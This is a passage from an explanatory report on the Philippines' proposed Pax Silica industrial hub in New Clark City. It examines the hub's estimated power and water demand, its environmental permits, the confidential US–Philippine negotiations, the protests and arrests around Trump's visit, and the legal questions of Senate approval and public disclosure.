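A chip fabrication plant washes each wafer many times with ultrapure water, because a trace of mineral or dust can ruin a circuit. Making 1,000 gallons of ultrapure water takes 1,400 to 1,600 gallons of ordinary water, according to The PHinsider (2026), and an average plant uses 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day. Without recycling, one such plant would need 53 million to 61 million litres of ordinary water a day, most of what the BCDA expects the whole hub to use.

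The plant also needs uninterrupted power, since even a brief outage can spoil every wafer in production. When a winter storm cut electricity to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company lost work on about 71,000 wafers and took more than a month to return to normal.

Assembly plants use purified water too, for cutting wafers and plating metal parts, but much less of it. Data centres use electricity around the clock and need cooling. Evaporating water is the cheapest way to cool them in hot weather. Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of American data centres, points out that this extra demand comes on the hottest days, when the grid is already strained. Tarlac has many hot days, so an annual average would understate the capacity needed in both the pipes and the power lines.

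The table shows roughly how the totals depend on the tenants. It assumes that ordinary factories fill the 60 per cent of the site outside the parks, and that each hectare of factories uses 300 kilowatts of power and 50 cubic metres of water a day. It also assumes that the fabrication plant draws 100 megawatts and recycles no water, and that the data centres draw 400 megawatts and evaporate 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Bulatlat's *Experts challenge gov’t claims on Pax Silica* (2026) reports that 400 megawatts is the low end of the Philippine technology department's projection for New Clark City.

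| Tenants | Power | Water a day |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly and electronics plants only | 300 MW | 50 million litres |
| The same, plus one fabrication plant | 400 MW | 105 million litres |
| The same, plus data centres instead | 700 MW | 65 million litres |
| All three | 800 MW | 125 million litres |

None of these comes near 3 gigawatts, even if the factories use twice as much power as assumed. A nickel refinery would add tens of megawatts. Bingcang said in July that a single hyperscale data centre could need 300 to 600 megawatts, so five to ten of them would need 3 gigawatts. The figure probably came from a calculation like this, and the BCDA should publish a new one for the factories it now describes.

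The water estimates are more plausible. Mendoza's 130 million litres is reasonable for a site with a fabrication plant and some data centres, and the BCDA's range fits a site with mostly assembly plants. But the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported in August that the Philippine Anti-Red Tape Authority, which oversees business permits, still describes the hub as a place for wafer fabrication. If that is the plan, the BCDA's estimate allows little water for it.

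### Where the electricity would come from

The proposals so far would cover less than half of 3 gigawatts. The largest is a gas-fired plant of about 1,200 megawatts, which the BCDA is studying with the US International Development Finance Corporation. The BCDA has also asked I Squared Capital, which proposed the jet fuel pipeline from Subic, to look at a pipeline for liquefied natural gas.

Acwa Power, a Saudi company, plans to build up to 500 megawatts of solar panels with batteries in New Clark City. The project would cost at least $400,000 a megawatt, according to Radar.ph. Solar panels in Luzon average about a sixth of their rated output, so the full 500 megawatts would average roughly 85. A waste-to-energy plant that Manila Bulletin (2025) reported last November would add 12 megawatts by burning up to 600 tonnes of rubbish a day.

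Together these would be enough for the 800-megawatt hub in the table, if the gas plant is built. Two groups of engineers and computer professionals told Bulatlat that meeting the BCDA's estimate with solar power alone could need thousands of extra hectares, and they may have understated it. At about one hectare per megawatt of capacity, a constant 3 gigawatts would need some 18,000 hectares of panels, nearly twice the area of New Clark City.

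The National Grid Corporation of the Philippines, which runs the transmission network, plans to build a substation for the city at a cost of nearly 7 billion pesos, according to Manila Bulletin's *US Pax Silica alliance prompts ₱7-billion power expansion in New Clark City* (2026). The substation would deliver power generated elsewhere. The government's latest large renewable auction awarded 10.2 gigawatts of capacity, mostly solar and wind, which might average 2 gigawatts of output. The rest of the country needs that power too.

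Power companies and tenants may also wait for each other. Energy Undersecretary Rowena Guevara said a company needs 20 years to recover the cost of a power plant, so the government wants tenants to commit to staying that long, Esmael reports. Tenants will hesitate to commit before they know they will have power. Bingcang said one data centre operator studied the site for about two months and then chose Malaysia because the Philippines lacked electricity, according to *Pax Silica Tarlac site not for data centers, but manufacturing hubs* (Amor, 2026).

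Coal supplies about 60 per cent of the Philippines' electricity, according to Gulf News' *Gigawatt-scale solar and storage reshape Luzon grid amid rising power demand*. At 0.7 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a 3-gigawatt hub on grid power would cause about 18 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Gas would be cleaner, but the country's main gas field, Malampaya, is running down, so the new plant would probably depend on imports and world prices.

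#### Prices compared with rival sites

*A Critical Look at Pax Silica* (Poblador, 2026) says Philippine electricity is the most expensive in the region after Singapore's. *Digital crossroads*, a guide for investors by the law firm White & Case, is more optimistic. Wholesale prices fell from about 10 US cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 7.4 cents in early 2025. A 2025 white paper found that the Philippines could compete with Thailand and Malaysia on power costs and was much cheaper than Singapore.

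That comparison has limits. Meralco, the electricity distributor for Metro Manila and nearby provinces, sponsored the white paper, which covers Meralco's own area. The paper also assumes that companies choose their supplier well and use tax incentives, which let some of them deduct twice what they spend on power. At a 20 per cent tax rate, the extra deduction saves a profitable company tax equal to about a fifth of its power bill, and the government loses that revenue. Each additional cent per kilowatt-hour would cost a 3-gigawatt hub about $260 million a year.

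The Post warns that other electricity customers may also help pay for grid upgrades built mainly for technology companies. Energy Secretary Sharon Garin has promised that consumers "will have protection", and her department is drafting rules on how to power the project. The 7-billion-peso substation would add little to a household bill if its cost were spread across all of Luzon's customers. A power shortage would cost households more, because a large new user raises the wholesale price for everyone when supply is tight.

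### Where the water would come from

Mendoza's estimate is equal to 130,000 cubic metres of water a day. New Clark City now gets about 30,000, according to Manila Bulletin (2026), so the hub would need more than four times the city's current supply. Maynilad, a Manila water company, and South Korea's state-owned K-Water have proposed a 15-billion-peso water and wastewater project for the city. The BCDA would own 30 per cent of the venture, according to Context.ph (2026).

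The water Mendoza estimates the hub would use in a year could irrigate one rice crop on about 2,400 hectares. The BCDA's range would be enough for 1,200 to 1,600 hectares. Both comparisons assume that a square metre of rice needs about 2,000 litres per crop, the figure in LB Times' *PhilRice introduces controlled irrigation*. The area is a small part of Tarlac's rice land, but the water would matter to farmers who draw on the same streams. They are already short of promised water. The province's long-delayed Balog-Balog irrigation project was unfinished last November despite getting 7 billion pesos between 2015 and 2020, according to *Lacson* (2025), a statement from Senator Panfilo Lacson's office.

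The BCDA wants to collect rain and surface water instead of pumping groundwater. Bingcang said in July that the system could later expand to 300 million litres a day and share any surplus with nearby communities, DZRH reported. Studies have linked heavy pumping in Pampanga and Bulacan to sinking land, BusinessWorld reports, so avoiding groundwater is sensible. Parts of Bulacan are sinking by about 11 centimetres a year.

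But the rain that falls on the site would not meet the hub's needs. With about two metres of rain a year, the site would receive some 32 million cubic metres, while the planned 120 million litres a day adds up to 44 million cubic metres a year. The BCDA would have to collect water from a much larger area, taking some that now flows to other users. Most of the rain also falls between May and October. Supplying 120 million litres a day through a six-month dry season would take nearly 22 million cubic metres of storage, equivalent to a reservoir 10 metres deep covering about 220 hectares.

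A dry year would be the best test of the water supply. *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), a brief from the Philippine environmental group Center for Environmental Concerns, cites the national weather agency's forecast of an 81 per cent chance of a very strong El Niño between October 2026 and January 2027. El Niño usually brings drought to the Philippines. The hub will not exist by then, but the BCDA could use the coming months to measure how much water its streams hold in a dry year.

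Senator Raffy Tulfo asked who would get priority if supplies ran short (Mitra, 2026, *Tulfo files resolution seeking Senate inquiry into Pax Silica Hub*). Parts of Tarlac and Pampanga already have water problems. The lease could require factories to cut their use before households and farms do.

Desalination is another option, but critics object that it takes a lot of energy. At a typical 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, producing all of Mendoza's 130,000 cubic metres a day would take about 19 megawatts, plus the power to pump the water from the coast. That is small compared with the hub's other power needs. The cost of the plant and a long pipeline would be a greater obstacle.

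### Wastewater and permits

Recycling can greatly reduce a fabrication plant's demand for new water. TSMC has aimed to recycle 90 per cent at its plants in Arizona. At that rate, the average plant described above would need only 5 million to 6 million litres of new water a day, though a critic told Fortune (2024) that the remaining tenth still adds up to a full day's supply every ten days. Few plants recycle that much, and treating the water takes energy and leaves more concentrated waste.

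TSMC's wastewater discharge rose by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2022. Chipmaking also uses PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that ordinary treatment does not destroy, and manufacturers have opposed a US ban on them. Assembly plants would discharge less, but their plating lines can release copper, nickel and acid. Engineers would need to know which tenants were coming before they could design a shared treatment plant.

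The BCDA recognised in its biodiversity and hydrology studies that New Clark City is ecologically sensitive, according to the Center for Environmental Concerns. The biodiversity assessment dates from 2019, seven years before anyone proposed the hub. The center wants a study of the combined effects of the mines, power plants and factories, because permitting each factory separately would miss them. Wetlands International argues that the government and the developers must prove that local water can support the project.

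In July the palace said Marcos was making sure that the project would follow the law and not harm the environment, Asia Electronics Industry reported. Philippine law sets out several permits that would test this:

| Requirement | Main law | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental compliance certificate | Presidential Decree 1586 | The project's overall impact |
| Water permit | Water Code | Taking water from rivers or wells |
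| Discharge permit | Clean Water Act | Wastewater |
| Permit to operate | Clean Air Act | Emissions from boilers, generators and factories |
| Hazardous waste registration | Republic Act 6969 | Storing and disposing of toxic waste |

The hub did not yet have its compliance certificate when GMA News' *How would Pax Silica sustain its water demand?* described it as a future requirement. Individual factories cannot have theirs either, because no tenant has confirmed a plant. To get a certificate, an applicant must agree the scope of a study, carry it out, and submit it for government review and a decision. The environment bureau takes at least 40 days to process an application, according to the legal guide *Mining 2025* (Bunye and Evangelista, 2025). The study takes longer, since a sound one would measure streams in both the wet and dry seasons. Applicants must also show that they consulted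 people on the site and in neighbouring areas.

Orejas reports in *Host town seeks more info on Pax Silica* that the mayor of Capas, Roseller Rodriguez, has asked the BCDA to "enlighten" the town about the project. Rodriguez wrote that no nearby community would bear more of its environmental problems. The Anti-Red Tape Authority promises faster permits without weaker safeguards. Tulfo doubts that the government can enforce those safeguards, citing its trouble with a steel company in Magalang, Pampanga, whose site he said was about one three-hundredth the size of the hub.

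## How is the agreement being negotiated, and what has the public been shown?

The BCDA and the US State Department are negotiating the framework agreement in private. Neither has published a draft, so Filipinos know about it almost entirely from officials' descriptions. Philippine trade officials were still aiming to sign by the end of 2026 when Smith wrote on 23 November, and neither government had announced a signing by early December.

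### A signing date that kept moving

In early July, Finance Secretary Frederick Go cautiously gave the year-end target for signing the deal, saying, "From what I understand, this is a priority," according to BusinessWorld's *DoF prioritizes signing of Pax Silica deal within the year* (2026). President Marcos promoted the hub in his State of the Nation Address on 27 July, despite the environmental objections noted in Daily Tribune's *Marcos pushes Pax Silica AI hub amid environmental concerns* (2026).

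In July, Bingcang forecast a final text by mid-October, in time for the State Department's November target. But at the start of November he said there was no definite date.

Palace press officer Claire Castro gave the fullest public account of the process on 4 November, as reported in *Philippines Awaits US Response on Pax Silica Deal for High-Tech Industrial Hub* (Ayeng, 2026). She said the BCDA had submitted a memorandum with the trade department and met the office of the executive secretary, the president's chief aide. The office gave the BCDA guidance for the talks, and the Philippines was now waiting for the US to respond to the draft. Castro could not confirm that Marcos had read it himself.

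Six days later, trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo ruled out a signing at the summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which the Philippines was about to host. He did not want to "distract attention" from regional initiatives, according to *How Trump's Pax Silica AI Hub Deal Could Impact Indigenous Peoples* (Giella, 2026). The US ambassador, Lee Lipton, said a signing there had never been under consideration.

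Castro's account suggests a simpler reason, that the text was not ready, though Rodolfo's reason may also be true. A signing that week would also have been awkward for Marcos, who soon afterwards discussed investment with Chinese executives on a Beijing roadshow, pictured in *Marathon diplomacy* (Ayeng, 2026).

Philippine officials say the agreement will rest on Philippine law, include a clause preserving national sovereignty and give foreign staff no diplomatic immunity, according to a summary carried with Oliquino (2026), in *DFA mum on Pax Silica signing ahead of Trump's Manila visit*. Helberg, however, said in a podcast that in a first phase the State Department would be "taking into custody" the zone, and that long-term development would follow in a second phase, according to Rosete (2026), in *‘Make Pax Silica deal public’*. Bingcang denied that the United States would take custody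 of the site and called the project regular business.

"Custody" could mean only holding the lease while the two sides plan the site, which would match the two rent-free years in the term sheet. It could also mean control over who enters and which rules apply. A sovereignty clause would not rule out such control, so the detailed articles on policing, taxes and disputes matter more than that clause.

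### The Senate hearing of 14 August

The Senate questioned officials four months after the Philippines joined Pax Silica. Senator Raffy Tulfo had filed a resolution seeking an inquiry. Newsbytes.PH reported that officials admitted there was still no development plan and that consultation was unfinished.

Without a development plan, the BCDA cannot tell how much land, water or power the tenants need, yet it is negotiating terms that may bind it for decades. A framework can leave such details to later contracts. But if it fixed the site's boundaries or promised the whole area to one master lessee, residents would be consulted only after the governments had made the decision.

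The Senate can summon officials to find out more, but they can claim executive privilege. In *Neri v. Senate Committee on Accountability* (2008), the Supreme Court let a former economic planning secretary refuse to answer three questions on his conversations with the president about a Chinese-built broadband network. An official who declined to disclose the palace's guidance to the BCDA would probably cite that case.

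### Trump's visit to Manila

Marcos and Trump met at Malacañang, the presidential palace, on Wednesday 18 November. *Pax Silica signing not part of Trump’s visit agenda* (2026), by the Philippine investigative outlet VERA Files, puts the meeting on Tuesday, but it also says that Trump landed late that afternoon, ahead of official meetings the next day. *Trump lauds defense alliance with Philippines ahead of China talks* (2026), a Reuters story in Interaksyon, gives Wednesday, and its photograph of the two presidents at lunch has the same date.

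"There is no signing," Lipton told reporters at the palace that day, and Marcos agreed that the hub was not on the agenda (Guay, 2026, *Marcos says Pax Silica deal will not be signed during Trump's visit*). Two days earlier, Foreign Secretary Theresa Lazaro had declined to speculate, although Rodolfo had already ruled out a signing. Her caution probably helped the rumours persist.

Trump said the US had also concluded a "very big trade deal" with the Philippines, separate from the hub, according to Interaksyon's *Trump says US has concluded 'very big trade deal' with Philippines* (2026). Manila said that it had signed nothing and described only an understanding on economic cooperation, according to Outlook India's *Trump Philippines Trade Deal* (2026). The Philippine ambassador in Washington called it a broad American offer to supply food and energy, with terms still to be worked out, Smith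 reports. As with the hub, the American announcement came before an agreed text.

The White House also announced a cloud-computing partnership under its SI (superintelligence) Exports Program. The partnership includes a plan to modernise the Philippine defence department's cloud, the remote computers on which the department stores data and runs software. It does not affect the lease in Tarlac, the rules for tenants or the people who live there, and it could go ahead without the hub. But it is openly military, so anyone who mistook it for part of the hub would have good reason to doubt that the hub is commercial.

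According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration three days before the two presidents met. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on secure industrial hubs. The Philippines did not sign. Unless it signs or is invited, other countries could set common standards for hubs while Manila is still negotiating the terms of its own.

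### Who is for it and who is against it

#### Protests and arrests

Opponents held protests in several Philippine cities from July to September. In July, Bayan, a left-wing alliance, demonstrated against Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio while Rubio was in Manila for a meeting of foreign ministers. In August, protesters marched to the US embassy through heavy monsoon rain (Marquez, 2026, *Rain or shine, No to Pax Silica*).

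More groups joined the opposition before Trump's visit. GABRIELA, a women's political organisation, led a protest near the embassy on 9 November. Giella reports that the group predicts a "militarized industrial enclave" with security forces paid for by the United States. No published plan for the hub includes such forces. A network at the University of the Philippines urged the university not to become a "passive participant" in strategic industries under foreign control. According to Smith, opponents also demonstrated outside the capital, in Isabela, Baguio and Batac, which is in Marcos's home province.

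Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people took part in the protests in Manila around the summit, and counted at least 245 arrests, including those of journalists covering the protests. The Philippine Commission on Human Rights, an independent state body, said police at first denied its investigators access to the detainees. On 19 November the broadcaster TV5 reported that 236 people arrested in Muntinlupa, at the southern end of Metro Manila, had been released pending further investigation.

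VERA Files reported that police in the city of Manila said officers did nothing wrong when they arrested nine protesters who had tried to march to the convention centre where leaders were meeting. Those nine and the 236 arrested in Muntinlupa add up to 245, the same number Human Rights Watch counted, so they are probably the same people. If so, the Manila police were defending only nine of the 245 arrests.

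#### Supporters

The hub's most prominent supporters are in the government, including Marcos, Go, Rodolfo and the ambassador in Washington. Oliquino reported in July that the ambassador expects the hub to strengthen the country militarily as well as economically. That fits poorly with Marcos's insistence that security played no part in the decision. Lipton calls the hub "exciting" and expects "rigorous discussions" of how it would affect everyone involved.

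Business support comes with conditions, such as the Management Association of the Philippines' demand for full Philippine jurisdiction. The protesters want much the same on jurisdiction, but they and the managers disagree about whether a foreign-led industrial estate is worth having once those protections are in place.

No pollster appears to have published a survey about the hub. *Protest rally against U.S. President Trump and State Secretary Rubio* (Marquez, 2026) notes that Filipinos generally tell pollsters they trust the United States. That is weak evidence of support for the project, since a person can trust an ally and still oppose giving it a 99-year lease. The size of the protests is no better a measure of public opinion, because 6,000 committed opponents could belong to a small minority or a large majority.

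### What the public can read

The two governments have published the general aims and an early outline of the land arrangement. They have not yet published most of the details an outsider would need to check the terms.

| Document or information | What the public has |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration | Full text |
| State Department fact sheet on the hub | Full text, with no investment figure or timeline |
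| Preliminary term sheet for the land | Posted online by the Board of Investments, with the rent, the length of the lease and the hub's rules left open |
| Draft framework agreement | Officials' descriptions only |
| BCDA memorandum to the palace, and the palace's guidance | Castro's statement that they exist |
| Companies interested in the site | Changing totals and a wish list |
| Investors' development plan | Nothing, because investors had not submitted one by August |
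| Boundary map | Nothing, because the BCDA refused AFP's request |
| Census of residents | Bingcang's estimate of 200 people, without the full results |
| Basis for the $10 billion estimate | Nothing |

Some of these gaps are easier to defend than others. Companies often ask for confidentiality before they commit, and a negotiator has reason to hide how far it would compromise on rent. Publishing a boundary map would not reveal either side's bargaining position, because both governments have already announced the site's size and location. The BCDA could publish the map now, along with the census if names and other personal details were removed.

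American taxpayers do not have full information either. The $250 million for the Pax Silica investment fund is only an announced intention, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records it examined how much Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. A US Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica. Congress could learn more about the programme from that strategy, but the document might not include the names of the projects or companies that would receive money.

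### Would the Philippine Senate have to approve it?

Under Article VII, section 21 of the Philippine constitution, a treaty or international agreement is valid only if two-thirds of all senators, or 16 of 24, concur. The Supreme Court has long allowed presidents to conclude executive agreements without a Senate vote, although the section, read literally, would cover every agreement with another state.

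In *Commissioner of Customs v. Eastern Sea Trading* (1961), the court said that treaties usually deal with political issues, changes in national policy or permanent arrangements, while executive agreements fill in the details of established policy or make more temporary arrangements. The court has since treated this distinction as a guide and given presidents some choice between the two. In the 2016 case on American access to Philippine bases, it said that an executive agreement must carry out the constitution, an existing law or a treaty, and cannot create new obligations without such a basis.

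Officials have called the document for the hub a "framework agreement" and a "framework arrangement", but neither name determines its legal status. Under a 1997 executive order, the Department of Foreign Affairs determines whether an international agreement is a treaty or an executive agreement. Opponents could then challenge that decision in court.

The text might also be a contract rather than an international agreement. In the 2012 railway case involving a BCDA subsidiary, the Chinese contractor argued that its contract was an executive agreement. The Supreme Court disagreed because the contractor was not a state and Philippine law governed the contract. The same reasoning would probably apply if the BCDA signed a lease with a private developer under Philippine law. An agreement signed by the State Department is harder to classify because the department acts for a state.

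| Form | Who approves it | What it can do | When the public would see the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and at least 16 senators | Change how existing laws apply to the hub, within the constitution | Before the Senate votes |
| Executive agreement | The president | Carry out existing laws and treaties | Probably after signing, unless the government publishes it earlier |
| Contract | The BCDA, with guidance from the palace | Set rent, services and penalties within existing law | On request, once the government has settled on definite terms |

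As officials describe it, the framework would apply Philippine law, grant no immunity and arrange a lease under existing statutes. That fits the usual description of an executive agreement, so it would probably not need Senate approval. The argument for a treaty would be much stronger if the final text exempted the hub from ordinary courts, gave American officials enforcement powers there or changed the tax laws. Congress would have to approve new tax exemptions in any case.

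Opponents can also argue that a 99-year lease is hard to call temporary, and that leasing a whole district to a foreign government would be a new policy. The government could answer that Congress approved leases of that length when it amended the Investors' Lease Act. But the Act deals with investors, so that answer is weaker if the tenant is the US government.

The president also has political reasons to want a Senate vote, even if the law does not require one. A treaty approved by 16 senators would be harder for the next administration to disown, and investors say they fear such reversals. But Marcos might not get the 16 votes, or senators might attach conditions Washington would reject.

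### The demand for a draft

Bayan asked the government in November to release the draft, including every provision on territorial control, jurisdiction, exemptions from regulation, taxes and security. It also wants to see the privileges the Trump administration has requested. "We say no to secret negotiations or backroom deals," the group said, according to Rosete. Calls for openness have also come from outside the left. The Inquirer argued in an April editorial, soon after the hub became public, that a transparent review would remove the "red flags" raised by the lack of detail.

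The palace has not given a detailed argument for secrecy. In early November it said people should wait for the American reply because "it's only a draft agreement". It has since invited students to submit a position paper as the start of a dialogue. Smith objects that people cannot comment meaningfully on an agreement they cannot read. The students can still say what they want the agreement to contain, which would be more useful before the two sides settle the text, but they cannot point out loopholes in clauses they have not seen.

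Both sides can find some support in Philippine law. The constitution guarantees access to information on matters of public concern. In *Chavez v. Public Estates Authority* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this right covers negotiations on a government contract before anyone signs it, once officials have reached a definite proposal. The court made exceptions, including for diplomatic and military secrets.

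Six years later, in *Akbayan v. Aquino*, the court applied the diplomatic exception to a trade agreement with Japan. It let the government keep negotiating offers confidential, even after the agreement was public, because negotiators might otherwise be unwilling to make concessions. But the court said that the government could not keep the final text secret indefinitely.

Which precedent applies depends on what kind of agreement the hub's framework is. If it is an ordinary business contract, as Bingcang describes it, the 2002 ruling supports disclosing its definite terms before signing. If it is a diplomatic agreement, the government has a better case for secrecy but has to explain why the Senate should not vote on it. So far officials have described the project as commercial but treated the draft as a diplomatic document.

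A lawsuit could delay the signing. In August 2008 the Supreme Court stopped the government from signing an agreement on ancestral land with a Muslim rebel group, one day before the planned ceremony in Kuala Lumpur. Local officials had sued to see the text. The court later struck the agreement down by eight votes to seven, partly because the government had not consulted the affected communities. That agreement would have required changes to the constitution, which the hub's framework apparently would not. But the hub also involves an ancestral claim and unfinished consultations, so the government would be taking a risk by signing before completing them.

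The BCDA could meet some of the demand for disclosure by publishing the clauses it has proposed on sovereignty, courts, labour and military use, while keeping Washington's offers confidential. The European Commission took this approach during trade talks with the United States in 2015, when it published many of its own proposals but not the American ones. Publishing the clauses would weaken the BCDA's position on some points, because the public could see any later retreat, but it might also help Filipino negotiators refuse American requests.

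If neither government releases the text first, a US law may require its publication. The State Department must normally post a binding international agreement online within 120 days after it takes effect, with exceptions that include classified material. Filipinos would then be able to read the terms only after they had taken effect.
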